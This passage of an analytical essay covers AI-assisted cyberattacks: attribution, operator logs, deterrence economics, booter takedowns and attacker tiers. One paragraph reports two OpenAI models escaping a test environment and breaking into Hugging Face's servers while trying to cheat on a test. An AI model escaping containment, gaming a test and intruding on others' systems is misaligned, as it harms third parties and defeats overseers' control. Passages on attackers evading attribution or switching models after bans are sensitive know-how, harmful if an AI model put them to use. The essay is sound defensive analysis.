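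In a network attack, AI avoids this problem without teaching the operator anything, because the agent uses something like practical know-how on the operator's behalf. BabidiGhost benefited from that know-how without having learned any.

In a physical attack, a person has to do the work, so a chatbot's help depends on what it can teach them. It conveys *techne* very well, better than the manuals of 2010 did, because it can explain a point again or adapt it to someone's circumstances. It may also convey some *mētis*. A person can describe what went wrong, or send a photograph, and ask what to change, which is closer to having a teacher than to reading a manual. But the person has to notice the problem and describe the details that matter, and a novice often can't. The rocket developers in Yemen were not novices and probably knew which details to report to Claude.

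Laboratory trials are needed to measure how much practical know-how AI can pass on to a real novice, because the published attacks can't show it. Skill is a more plausible bottleneck for violence than for fraud, because a violent attacker doesn't need a victim to pay or a launderer to help. As of 2026, the skill bottleneck is also harder for AI to remove for violence than for fraud, at least while the attacker has to do the work by hand.

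## Identifying attackers when sophistication no longer identifies them

Investigators could once narrow the suspects in a complicated intrusion to the few people skilled enough to carry it out. With AI agents, more people can carry one out. Agents also weaken some of the other evidence investigators use, but they create detailed records of what operators asked for.

### Type, group and person

Attribution involves three questions: what type of actor was responsible (such as a government, a criminal gang or a lone activist), which group it was, and which person gave the orders. An investigator can answer one without the others. Police might know who broke into a ministry but not whether a government paid him.

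*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, not a puzzle that is either solved or unsolved. Technical analysts work out how the attackers got in. Other analysts combine those findings with political context and other intelligence, and compare possible explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. These later judgments are usually less certain than the technical findings, because investigators can learn from log files how someone entered a network but rarely why.

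Adding different kinds of evidence often improves attribution. In 1998 investigators discovered the Moonlight Maze intrusions, in which spies stole data from the US Department of Defense, NASA and other organisations. Military intelligence staff started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images to see whether suspected buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. Together, this evidence pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

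When the attacker is a state, investigators mainly want to identify the organisation, but a person can lead them to it. In 2014 one man's carelessness helped to answer all three questions. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to the man, who had a public photo album. Details in a folder called "office" led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

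### What type of actor?

Anthropic told investigators in its September 2026 report that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation." Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how this could happen. The figures below are invented.

Suppose investigators know from experience that states carry out 30% of the attacks they see and criminals carry out the rest. Suppose also that 80% of state attacks are sophisticated, compared with 10% of criminal ones. Out of 100 attacks, 24 would be sophisticated state attacks and 7 would be sophisticated criminal attacks. A sophisticated attack would therefore have a 24 in 31 chance of coming from a state, or 77%:

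P(state | sophisticated) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.77

If AI then raises the sophisticated share of criminal attacks to 60%, criminals launch 42 sophisticated attacks instead of 7. The chance that a sophisticated attack came from a state falls to 24 in 66, or 36%, even though states have not changed their behaviour. Sophistication is then nearly useless as a clue, since investigators would have guessed 30% without it.

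A crude attack also becomes slightly less informative. The chance that a state was behind it rises from 9% to 18%, because fewer criminals now attack crudely. If criminals also attacked twice as often, the chance that a sophisticated attack came from a state would fall to 22%.

Buchanan's Belfer Center paper suggests that sophistication was a poor clue even before AI agents. The 10% figure assumes that analysts call an attack sophisticated only when it is, but breached companies use the word for ordinary attacks. If people called half of all criminal attacks sophisticated, the label would imply only a 41% chance of a state attacker, even without AI. Capable attackers can also look unsophisticated by using public tools, as the hacker Phineas Fisher largely did.

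Some kinds of sophistication still narrow the list of suspects. For example, Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, used four or five previously unknown software flaws. Its creators needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and had to test the software, which would have required the same type of centrifuge. Rid and Buchanan concluded that probably no non-state group could have done that testing, and few governments could.

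Today the unknown flaws would be weaker evidence that a state was responsible, since the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used AI to find more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Sophistication still helps identify an attacker when it depends on something AI doesn't make easier to get, such as a room full of centrifuges or a source inside the target.

Restraint can also help identify an attacker. Stuxnet checked that it had reached the right target before doing damage, and the former US official Richard Clarke thought it felt as if a team of Washington lawyers had been involved. A criminal would usually have less reason to take such care.

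The choice of victims is probably the best substitute for sophistication in identifying an attacker. In its report, Anthropic linked one group to Russian state espionage partly because its targets included Ukrainian officials and companies that make drone parts. The group also spent several days studying a stolen drone vision system, which is hard to explain as ordinary crime. Anthropic cited the group's methods too, so it still treats the way an attacker works as evidence.

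In the invented example, suppose this kind of victim is ten times as common in state attacks as in criminal ones. If the choice of victim is independent of sophistication, the chance that the attacker is a state would rise from 36% to 85%. One good clue could therefore more than make up for the loss of sophistication as evidence.

The choice of victim is often much weaker evidence of who the attacker is. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report stole lists of party donors and records of people's political opinions, which a foreign intelligence service might also want. A hospital or telephone company could attract almost any type of attacker.

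When the evidence is ambiguous, investigators may fall back on what they already believe. Rid and Buchanan imagine the Saudi government discovering that a few local Shia activists attacked its national oil company. Saudi investigators might assume that Iran had directed them, even if the evidence did not fully support it. AI makes this mistake easier to make, because investigators can no longer argue that a few activists lacked the skill to act alone.

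It has therefore become harder to tell what type of actor carried out an attack, especially when investigators have only the traces it left and the victim would interest both spies and criminals.

### Which group?

Investigators often connect attacks by finding the same code in them. Stuxnet and a later spying program called Duqu shared important components that were not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both. But attacks that share code don't always come from the same group, because the security company FireEye found suppliers that gave the same software to several hacking groups.

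Free agent frameworks make this problem much more common. Several of the operations Anthropic describes used PentAGI, a publicly available framework, or programs derived from it. Finding PentAGI in two attacks may show only that two people downloaded the same software. An investigator could also mistake separate operators for one group. BabidiGhost, for instance, was the second operator using tools that SOCRadar traced to the same collective.

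AI can also make one group look like several. The Belfer Center paper describes an espionage toolkit called Project Sauron, whose operators used different infrastructure and techniques for each target. It went publicly undetected for at least five years. Buchanan thought keeping operations this separate was probably too expensive and complicated for an individual or small group.

Agents reduce the work needed to keep operations separate. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild the malware until those products no longer did. An investigator searching other networks for the original file would miss the new version. If a lone criminal could do the same, keeping operations separate would no longer suggest a large organisation.

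Coding style has similar limits. Programmers have habits in how they name things, arrange their code and write comments, and an analyst can look for the same habits in two programs. When an AI model writes the code, many of those habits come from the model. Even if an analyst can tell which model wrote a program, a popular model may have millions of users. How much of an operator's own style survives is uncertain, but it probably depends on how much of the code they write or edit. Someone like BabidiGhost, who had his agent do the programming, would leave little of his own style in the code.

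Rid and Buchanan offer a rule of thumb that experienced staff in bureaucratic organisations make fewer errors than lone activists, so frequent typing errors in common commands are a clue to an attacker's skill. If an AI agent types the commands, this clue disappears, although the agent may make mistakes of its own.

Language offered useful clues about who made Careto, a spying program that the security company Kaspersky exposed in 2014. Its code contained Spanish slang, including the word that gave it its name, and its creators had used computers with Spanish settings. Rid and Buchanan warned that a capable attacker could fake such clues fairly easily. With AI, someone who does not speak Spanish could fake them too, or write clean English that doesn't reveal their native language.

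Attackers who hide their language can still leave other links between their operations. Anthropic found an influence network that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms. But the sites shared the same hosting, and their addresses were registered from France within ten weeks of each other. Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency, though it could not confirm who had paid for the articles.

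What operators write to an agent may still reveal their own language. Cisco Talos examined an instruction file with headings and commands in English but working notes in French, and concluded with medium confidence that its owner spoke French. Talos thought that another operator, who wrote colloquial Turkish, might be in Turkey, but warned that language alone can't establish nationality or location.

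Working hours were another traditional clue. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, prosecutors described infrastructure that went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The schedule matched business hours in Shanghai. An AI agent can work through the night, and Breached.company (2026) infers that no human is involved in a campaign with no daily rhythm.

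That goes too far, since a person still has to give the agent a goal, and a team working in shifts could produce the same pattern. Activity without a daily rhythm is better evidence of automation than of who set it up. A record of the operator's instructions may still reveal when the operator works. Bandcampro's logs, for example, show when he took a break and suggest when he slept.

AI therefore makes it harder to identify a group from its code, language or working hours, but shared infrastructure and targets remain useful clues. Stored instructions could become a new way to link attacks. Propagandists reused some instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and an AI company that saw the same unusual text in two accounts would have good reason to connect them. Matching text would be weaker evidence if criminals began to share their files widely.

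### Which person?

Agents help investigators most in identifying the person behind an attack. A conventional intrusion may leave only scattered traces in the victim's network, but an agent's log can contain the operator's requests in their own words, along with the tools used and the model's reasoning. Operators may be indiscreet in those requests even when their scaffolding is good.

According to Help Net Security, the CV of the attacker in the OALABS Research case included his location, education and LinkedIn profile as well as his name. Later, while investigating whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to Claude. The researchers combined this with other evidence and concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa. Evidence from his victims' networks might have led investigators only to the server he had hijacked.

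SOCRadar got a similarly detailed record of BabidiGhost's orders from his open server, but such a record may not contain a legal name. An investigator may still need to connect an alias to a bank account, an old email address or a photograph.

Both men were careless, but an agent can also expose someone who takes precautions. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator with the aliases "knaithe" and "KnYuan". The operator used Telegram to send goals to an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Unit 42 counted attempts against more than 460 targets, some by the agent and some by hand.

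This operator was not a novice. The confirmed successes, including the theft of data from three organisations, came from the manual attacks, while the agent's autonomous attempts failed. The operator had also emptied folders of attack programs after use and turned off local storage of conversations with OpenAI's Codex.

Then, in response to a Telegram command, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. This made the operator's access keys, target lists and attack logs public. IT Brew quotes Unit 42's Andy Piazza as saying the researchers could read the instructions and see the operator trying out attacks. Unit 42 placed the operator in the city of Zhuhai and found a related project on GitHub. Unit 42 argues that manual work would not have produced some of this evidence.

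The exposed files also helped show what type of attacker this was. After seeing the wider range of victims and the operator's public work, Unit 42 called the operator an opportunistic attacker and self-described security researcher. Seen alone, the operator's attack on a Malaysian government body over several days might have looked like state espionage.

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another exposed server, used in an operation that scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900, with help from Claude Code and a second agent framework. A victim would probably have thought the attack was indiscriminate, but files on the server showed that the operator sorted through the victims afterwards and checked what the stolen data contained.

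### Records held by AI companies

Operators who erase evidence from their own machines may still leave records with an AI company. Rid and Buchanan noted that renting a server can create registration details and logs for investigators to follow. A commercial AI account can leave similar records, which may also show what the customer wanted to do.

In the Unit 42 case, OpenAI had disabled an account it believed was the operator's before Unit 42 contacted the company. Turning off local storage in Codex had not stopped OpenAI from keeping its own safety records. This limits what an operator can conceal, because deleting local files doesn't remove the company's records.

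These records can be personal. Anthropic located members of the Chinese-speaking espionage group in Changsha and knew which security company one of them hoped to join. Those details would narrow the search far more than a distinctive coding style. According to Axios, the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos recovered mostly used closed models, so AI companies probably hold records about many of them.

Company records are more useful when combined with outside evidence. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce political material that looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic connected the operator to an influence organisation with links to Russian intelligence, and the outside researchers' reporting independently confirmed the identities of people in the network.

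### Stolen accounts and private models

An account record is misleading if the attacker stole the account. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, the codes that let a program use someone's AI account. A custom tool switched between keys so that the hacktivist's requests blended in with the owners' requests. An investigator who looked only at the account names would have found the owners of the stolen keys rather than the hacktivist.

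Anthropic could tell from the requests that one French-speaking person was behind the campaign, even though the account names were uninformative. The OALABS researchers faced a related problem because the attacker they investigated had copied a developer's whole Claude installation, so the logs included months of the developer's innocent work on websites. A hurried investigator might have blamed the developer, but the researchers put the sessions in chronological order and could see where the developer's work ended and the break-ins began.

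Operators can avoid commercial accounts by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The news digest *2026-01-30 AI创业新闻* (2026) reports that researchers at SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting such models. These servers lack the monitoring that commercial AI companies provide by default.

Zenity Labs has caught attackers using exposed model servers in this way. In March 2026, one attacker connected an Ollama server to a framework with more than 150 hacking tools. Zenity's own sensors recorded this, so using a stranger's server carries some risk of leaving a record with the stranger. Running the model on the operator's own computer avoids that risk, but the agent's log may remain there, and police who seize the computer might find it.

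Even a complete record helps investigators only if they can obtain it. The operator in the Unit 42 case connected directly to DeepSeek's service, so a Chinese firm would hold any company record, and police outside China could find it difficult to get.

Attackers are also likely to become more discreet. Anthropic reports that influence operators increasingly hid their access to Claude with foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and services that masked their location. Its evidence on criminals is more mixed. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters stole login details on a huge scale but exposed a server's address and the access codes for several Telegram bots.

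Some mistakes would be easy to prevent. The developers of an agent framework could make it share files only from an empty folder, which would have prevented the exposure Unit 42 describes. Other attackers also learn what to avoid from published investigations. If scaffolding eventually handles concealment as well as it handles programming, unskilled operators would gain protection they now mostly lack. Published cases mostly involve careless operators, so it is unclear how quickly that will happen.

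More detailed records also give attackers something new to forge. Someone could leave a false CV on a server, or have an AI model write weeks of plausible conversations in another person's name. This is a reason to check even a very revealing log against other sources, since it is much harder to plant a false trail that also agrees with payment records, internet addresses and an AI company's own files.

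Investigators can probably identify a careless attacker more easily if the attacker used an agent rather than an older toolkit, because the agent records much more about its user. They don't get this help with someone careful enough to run a private model and delete its logs. That person may be harder to find than before if their agent also supplies unfamiliar code and fluent text in any language.

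Attackers who are easier to identify may still go unidentified. Rid and Buchanan point out that there are more incidents than investigators can handle, so how hard they look often depends on how much damage was done. If agents produce many more small intrusions, many careless operators could remain anonymous because nobody has time to find and read their logs.

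## What deters attackers who need no skill

Careless operators who are not identified go unpunished, so the threat of arrest may mean little to them. Whether more arrests would deter them depends on how attackers make decisions, and AI agents may be changing the kind of person who attacks.

### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as a choice in which people weigh costs against benefits. In a simplified version of his model, a person attacks if this sum is above zero:

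(chance of success × gain) − (chance of punishment × penalty) − effort

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack earns $10,000 and each attempt costs $100 in time and money. Each attempt also carries a 1% chance of punishment, which would be as bad for the attacker as losing $100,000. A novice who succeeds 2% of the time can expect to gain $200, lose $1,000 through punishment and spend $100 on the attempt. The attempt is worth −$900, so the novice doesn't attack. If an AI agent raises the chance of success to 30%, the expected gain rises to $3,000 and the attempt is worth +$1,900. The chance of punishment would have to rise from 1% to 2.9% to reduce that value to zero.

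Other changes would have the same effect. Courts could raise the penalty to the equivalent of $290,000, or defenders could cut the success rate from 30% to 11%.

Lower effort matters much less in this example. An attack that cost nothing would still be worth −$800 at a 2% success rate. In the Cairn attacks that Sanabria described, effort already cost only about $50 per successful break-in. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that one hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites.

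Attackers act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If carelessness raised a novice's real chance of punishment to 3%, the attack would have an expected value of −$100. But a novice who didn't know that the agent's logs were incriminating would still believe the risk was 1%, and would attack.

### Certainty, severity and delay

In the model, doubling the penalty deters people exactly as much as doubling the chance of punishment. Lengthening sentences usually costs less than increasing police work, so under the model, punishing a few people very severely seems to be the better policy.

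In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from reviews of the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of his work, calls that certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment itself.

Harsher penalties may have a weak effect partly because arrests are rare. When the chance of punishment is 1%, adding $50,000 to the penalty adds only $500 to the expected cost. Severity might matter more if arrests were common, so the weak effect doesn't prove that sentences are irrelevant.

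Attitudes to risk may matter too. *Does the Perceived Risk of Punishment Deter Criminally Prone Individuals?* (Wright, Caspi and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which students and prisoners made decisions about hypothetical price-fixing. The students responded more to the severity of the penalty, and the prisoners more to its certainty.

Punishment for hacking also tends to come late. Spanish police arrested Tyler Buchanan, a Scottish hacker linked to the group Scattered Spider, in June 2024. A US court sentenced him to six years in prison in November 2026, 29 months after his arrest (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*).

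Delayed punishment is a weaker threat to attackers who care little about the future. In the illustrative example, suppose an attacker gives a punishment two years away only a quarter of its weight. The $100,000 penalty then feels like $25,000, and the chance of punishment has to reach 11.6%, rather than 2.9%, before the attack stops being worthwhile.

### Arrests and sentences to December 2026

Police have arrested several people, most of them young, over attacks in which they used AI. Besides the earlier Japanese cases, Japanese authorities accused a 15-year-old in 2026 of using ChatGPT to develop software for an attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks, an animation company. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that the attack deleted those accounts and disrupted the company's services.

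Police in Seoul announced a much larger case in October 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), seven suspects allegedly stole 8.2 million pieces of information from more than 90 organisations. They demanded a total of 360 million won, roughly $250,000, from 38 of the organisations. Police kept the alleged ringleader, aged 32, in custody and referred him to prosecutors.

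*‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026) reports South Korea's first arrest for large-scale hacking with generative AI. The man had carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, so he was not a novice, although the headline stresses that he had no computing degree and presents the case as proof that anyone can now hack.

The case is better evidence that AI tools speed up attacks. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that the man adopted an AI coding agent and ARTEX at the end of August 2026 and broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days. The previous 30 or so had taken him about a year, so his rate rose roughly 16-fold, although some of the increase may have come from practice or easier targets.

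Launching attacks faster has two opposite effects on deterrence. If each attack carried an independent 1% chance of arrest, someone who attacked 60 times would have a 45% chance of arrest. But the sentence for 60 break-ins is rarely 60 times as long as the sentence for one, so each additional attack adds less to the sentence.

Only 15 of the Korean victims had reported damage when police announced the case. If most victims never notice the theft or don't report it, police have fewer chances to start an investigation.

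As of early December 2026, no prison sentence appears to have been reported for a break-in that an AI agent largely carried out. The Japanese man who wrote ransomware with chatbots received only a suspended sentence. Recent prison sentences for hacking are mostly for older crimes. In September 2026, a US court sentenced Cameron Wagenius, a former soldier, to 70 months in prison for hacking and extorting telecommunications companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). He committed the main thefts in 2024, and the reports of his case do not mention AI.

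This gap means that today's attackers have seen few people like them go to prison. It doesn't show that courts will be lenient, because prosecutions take years. The real chance of punishment is unknown, because nobody knows how many people have attacked with agents and escaped arrest.

### The selection argument

Agents may also attract people who are harder to deter. Learning to break into networks used to take years, and impulsive people were probably more likely to give up. If an agent makes that training unnecessary, a larger share of new attackers should be people who act on impulse and think little about consequences.

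Invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose 100,000 people would like to attack and 30% of them are impulsive. If 2% of the patient people and 0.5% of the impulsive ones complete the training, there are 1,400 patient attackers and 150 impulsive ones. If agents then enable 10% of each original group to attack, the number of patient attackers grows fivefold to 7,000 and the number of impulsive ones grows twentyfold to 3,000.

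The first half of the argument is plausible. Wright and colleagues cite a theory that impulsive people find it hard to persist in education or commit to a long-term career. But the need for training never screened out every reckless person. *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) describes how Wagenius bragged on criminal forums about the call records he had stolen. Unskilled and impulsive people could rent attacks long before AI agents, so any change should appear mainly in break-ins that used to require skill. There appear to be no data comparing how impulsive attackers were before and after AI agents.

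There is much better evidence on the second half of the argument, that impulsive people care less about punishment, and most of it suggests the opposite. Wright and colleagues used data from a study that followed about 1,000 people in Dunedin, New Zealand, from birth to age 26. At 18 and 21, participants said how likely they thought they were to get caught if they committed crimes. At 26, they reported which of 48 kinds of crime they had committed in the previous year.

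Perceived risk made the biggest difference to the people most inclined to crime. Among the quarter who saw themselves as most criminal, those who perceived the least risk reported an average of 7.5 kinds of crime, compared with 3.9 for those who perceived the most. Among the quarter who saw themselves as least criminal, the averages were 1.2 and 1.1. The estimated effect of perceived risk was also nearly seven times as large for people with very low self-control as for people with very high self-control, for whom it was not statistically significant.

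Some of this difference was inevitable, because people who commit almost no crimes can't commit many fewer. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used a method that allows for this. A more serious problem is that the study did not experimentally change anyone's perception of risk. People who have often escaped arrest may both think the risk is low and keep offending for other reasons. The crimes were also mostly offline, such as theft and drug offences.

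Earlier research was mixed. Wright and colleagues discuss a study in which neither the certainty nor the severity of punishment affected the drink-driving intentions of students whom the researcher called "incorrigible", but those students were no more impulsive than the others. Interviews with burglars in St Louis are a better reason to doubt deterrence, since about two-thirds avoided thinking about getting caught.

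The Dunedin results suggest that the selection argument is partly wrong. Impulsive people do respond to a risk if they believe in it, but many don't. Of the 241 people in the most criminal quarter, 99 were also in the quarter who perceived the least risk, and only 34 were in the quarter who perceived the most. Impulsive new attackers might therefore be deterred if police could convince them that arrest was likely.

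### Drunk and angry decisions

An impaired operator may be harder to deter than an impulsive one, because impairment can keep people who know the risk from acting on that knowledge. Exum (2002), in *Application and Robustness of the Rational Choice Perspective*, tested this with 84 male students. Exum randomly gave some of them vodka and orange juice, and angered some by having the experimenter falsely accuse them of arriving 30 minutes late. All the students then read about a bar fight and said how they would respond and what consequences they expected.

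Alcohol and anger together raised one measure of aggression but did not change the students' views of the costs and benefits of violence. If impairment works this way, telling a drunk and angry person about the penalty may achieve little, because they already know about it.

The experiment was small, and the students only stated what they would do. A bar fight is also a much quicker decision than a network attack, which used to take days or weeks of work, long enough for most people to sober up or calm down. Agents may remove some of that cooling-off period. Someone in a rage could give an agent a target and fall asleep while it keeps working. That is speculation, but it suggests a delay or a confirmation request might help more than a harsher law.

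### Police action against rented attacks

The best evidence on how unskilled online offenders respond to police comes from booters, which are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks overwhelm a website or internet connection with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of unlimited use at around $20 a month. Police believe most customers are minors, and many customers wrongly think using a booter is legal.

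Researchers have measured how police and other actions changed the number of attacks. The percentages below compare recorded attacks with the number predicted from earlier trends and seasonal patterns, except the December 2022 figure, which is an estimated fall in attack volume.

| Action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closed its booter section, October 2016 | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
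| A court sentenced people behind the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% fewer | 3 weeks |
| British police ran search adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stopped in the UK | About 6 months |
| Police closed the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% fewer | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seized 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |
| The FBI seized 49 booter domains, December 2022 | 20 to 40% fewer | At most 6 weeks |
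| Police seized 13 more domains, May 2023 | No significant effect | None |

Britain's National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on American targets kept growing during the campaign, which makes it more likely that the adverts caused the change in Britain. But Vu and colleagues note that the effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped.

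Takedowns cut attacks more sharply, but the market soon recovered. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers, also found that the December 2018 seizures reduced attacks only temporarily. After the December 2022 seizures, just over half of the booters returned, typically within a day. Their new sites drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, but smaller booters helped make up for the lost attacks. Part of the December 2022 drop in attacks may have been seasonal, because attacks often fall around Christmas.

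Police action can also provoke attacks. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for about four weeks, probably in revenge.

The operations affected how people talked about risk for longer than they reduced the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues found forum users expressing fear of arrest, whereas five years earlier users had mostly dismissed British police as unskilled. Of the 48 booters hit in the first wave, 23 never returned. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that driving away teenagers and other casual users would be a success even if committed criminals stayed. The market was still large enough for police to seize 53 more domains in April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

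This record is mildly encouraging for deterring unskilled people who use agents, since it shows that such people do react to a visible risk. But the adverts worked partly by correcting the belief that booters were legal, and few people who steal a company's customer records can think that is legal. Police can also seize the websites that booters depend on, but an attacker who has downloaded a free framework can keep using it after the original site disappears, as ARTEX's users did.

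### Defences and bans

Against impulsive or impaired attackers, defences have an advantage over punishment because they work even if the attacker never thinks about the consequences. A second login check blocks someone with a stolen password whether they are drunk or sober. Wagenius and his alleged accomplices took data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud storage company, whose accounts had exposed passwords and no such check. Snowflake has since made the check compulsory for every account.

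But a defence can stop an attack without discouraging the next one. Someone who doesn't fear punishment will attack whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost of trying. If a successful attack gains $10,000 and each attempt costs $100, attacking is worthwhile at any success rate above 1%. If an agent cuts the cost of an attempt to $4, the threshold falls to 0.04%. Defences could therefore prevent nearly all the harm while attackers kept trying. This may be why people kept using Cairn although most of the attacks failed.

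An attacker who meets a strong defence can also move on to another organisation. In the original illustrative example, suppose a basic defence cuts the success rate from 30% to 2%, and attackers can't tell in advance which organisations have it. About 68% of organisations would need the defence before the average success rate fell to 11%, the point at which attacking stops being worthwhile. One company can protect itself, but deterring attackers in general takes many companies, or a compulsory measure such as Snowflake's.

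AI companies can refuse requests and ban accounts. Both measures make success less likely and slow the attacker down, and neither requires identifying the attacker. Bans can also take effect within days, which fits the evidence that certain and prompt consequences deter people better than severe ones. Refusals seem to work best against the least skilled attackers, such as bandcampro and the beginner with the Android TVs.

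Losing an account is a mild penalty, and it often comes too late. Cawley (2025), in *Anthropic Stops Hacker From Using Claude AI to Breach Companies*, credits Anthropic with preventing several large hacks, but the extortionist it banned in 2025 had already affected at least 17 organisations.

A banned attacker can also change models. In autumn 2026 someone attacked at least five South Korean lenders and exposed customers' personal information. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, which come from three companies. A ban by one of them would probably have done little more than delay the attacker. Bans are weakened further because attackers can use stolen accounts or run models on their own computers.

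Bans are therefore most likely to stop casual attackers, who may not know where to find another model or how to run one. Like the British adverts, refusals could also warn people while they are considering a crime. No published study appears to have tested whether such a warning makes attackers stop or just try another model.

For unskilled attackers in general, the case for basic defences is strongest, because these defences don't depend on an attacker's judgement or on one company's control of a model. Punishment still matters, since without it even an attack with a tiny chance of success can be worth trying.

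### Retaliation between states

Governments also try to deter each other, and their problem is often deciding whether another state was responsible for an attack. A threat of retaliation deters a state only if that state expects its victim to identify it and be confident enough to retaliate.

Suppose a government considers punishing an innocent state twice as bad as letting a guilty one escape. It should then retaliate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that it has the right state. In the earlier example of sophisticated attacks by states and criminals, investigators could be 77% sure that a state was responsible before criminals had agents, but only 36% sure afterwards. The government would no longer be sure enough to retaliate, even before asking which state it was. A state that understood this could attack with less fear of retaliation and blame the attack on a criminal who had a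 good agent.

Other evidence can restore the threat of retaliation. In the same example, investigators' confidence rose to 85% when the victim was of particular interest to states. Governments also investigate the most damaging attacks much harder. Small attacks seldom led to retaliation in the first place, so the new doubt probably matters most for attacks that are serious enough to punish but don't justify a huge investigation.

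A government can avoid part of the problem by holding other states responsible for criminals who operate from their territory. It then needs to know where the attacker is, but not whether the attacker works for the state. Locating the attacker may still be hard. In the South Korean bank attacks, the security company CrowdStrike suggested the attacker might be a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but a Chinese speaker could be in many countries. Police also did not yet know whether they were looking for one person or a group.

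An attack may also have no human attacker in the usual sense. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a test. *Unprecedented* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent had acted on its own, but learned only the following week that OpenAI was responsible. If the two companies had been rival governments, the victim could have spent that week considering retaliation for an attack that nobody had ordered.

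A threat of retaliation can't deter an attack that nobody has decided to make, but it could still make people more careful with dangerous systems. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told O'Brien that switching off safeguards was "a human decision". The threat of punishment can influence that kind of decision.

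## Threat models that rank attackers by sophistication

Governments cannot deter every attack, so organisations have to decide which ones to prepare for. Many start by sorting possible attackers into tiers by sophistication. AI agents have made the lower tiers misleading, because a person in one can now attempt attacks that used to define a higher tier.

### How the rankings work

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report advising the US Department of Defense, sorted attackers into six tiers. It described vast numbers of attackers at the bottom and only a few countries at the top. Those countries could spend billions of dollars and years of work creating weaknesses in well-protected systems.

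STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, has a similar scale with seven levels of sophistication (OASIS Open, 2021). Much of its wording matches the board's.

| Tier | Attackers | Closest STIX level |
|---|---|---|
| I | People who run attack programs that others wrote | Minimal |
| II | People who can write their own tools to exploit known weaknesses | Advanced |
| III | Specialists who use previously unknown attack code, often to steal data and sell it | Expert |
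| IV | Well-funded professional teams, criminal or state, that discover new weaknesses | Innovator |
| V | States that plant weaknesses in products during design, manufacture or delivery | Strategic |
| VI | States that combine hacking with spies and military power, on a large scale | No equivalent |

STIX also has a "none" level for people who run tools they don't understand and an "intermediate" level for proficient users of other people's tools.

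Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) used five categories of attacker in a RAND report on how AI companies should protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The categories range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The top category covers operations equivalent to as many as 1,000 leading experts working for years with up to $1 billion and state powers such as intercepting communications. The report estimates which categories could carry out each of 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security. RAND has since applied the same categories to protecting the know-how behind AI progress.

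RAND's categories are easier to adapt to AI because they describe operations rather than people. If an agent does the work of ten people, an analyst can move a lone attacker up a category without treating the attacker as an expert.

### The hidden assumption

A ranking can lead a small organisation to reason like this:

1. Our likely attackers have little skill.
2. Attackers with little skill can't carry out advanced attacks.
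3. We therefore don't need to plan for advanced attacks.

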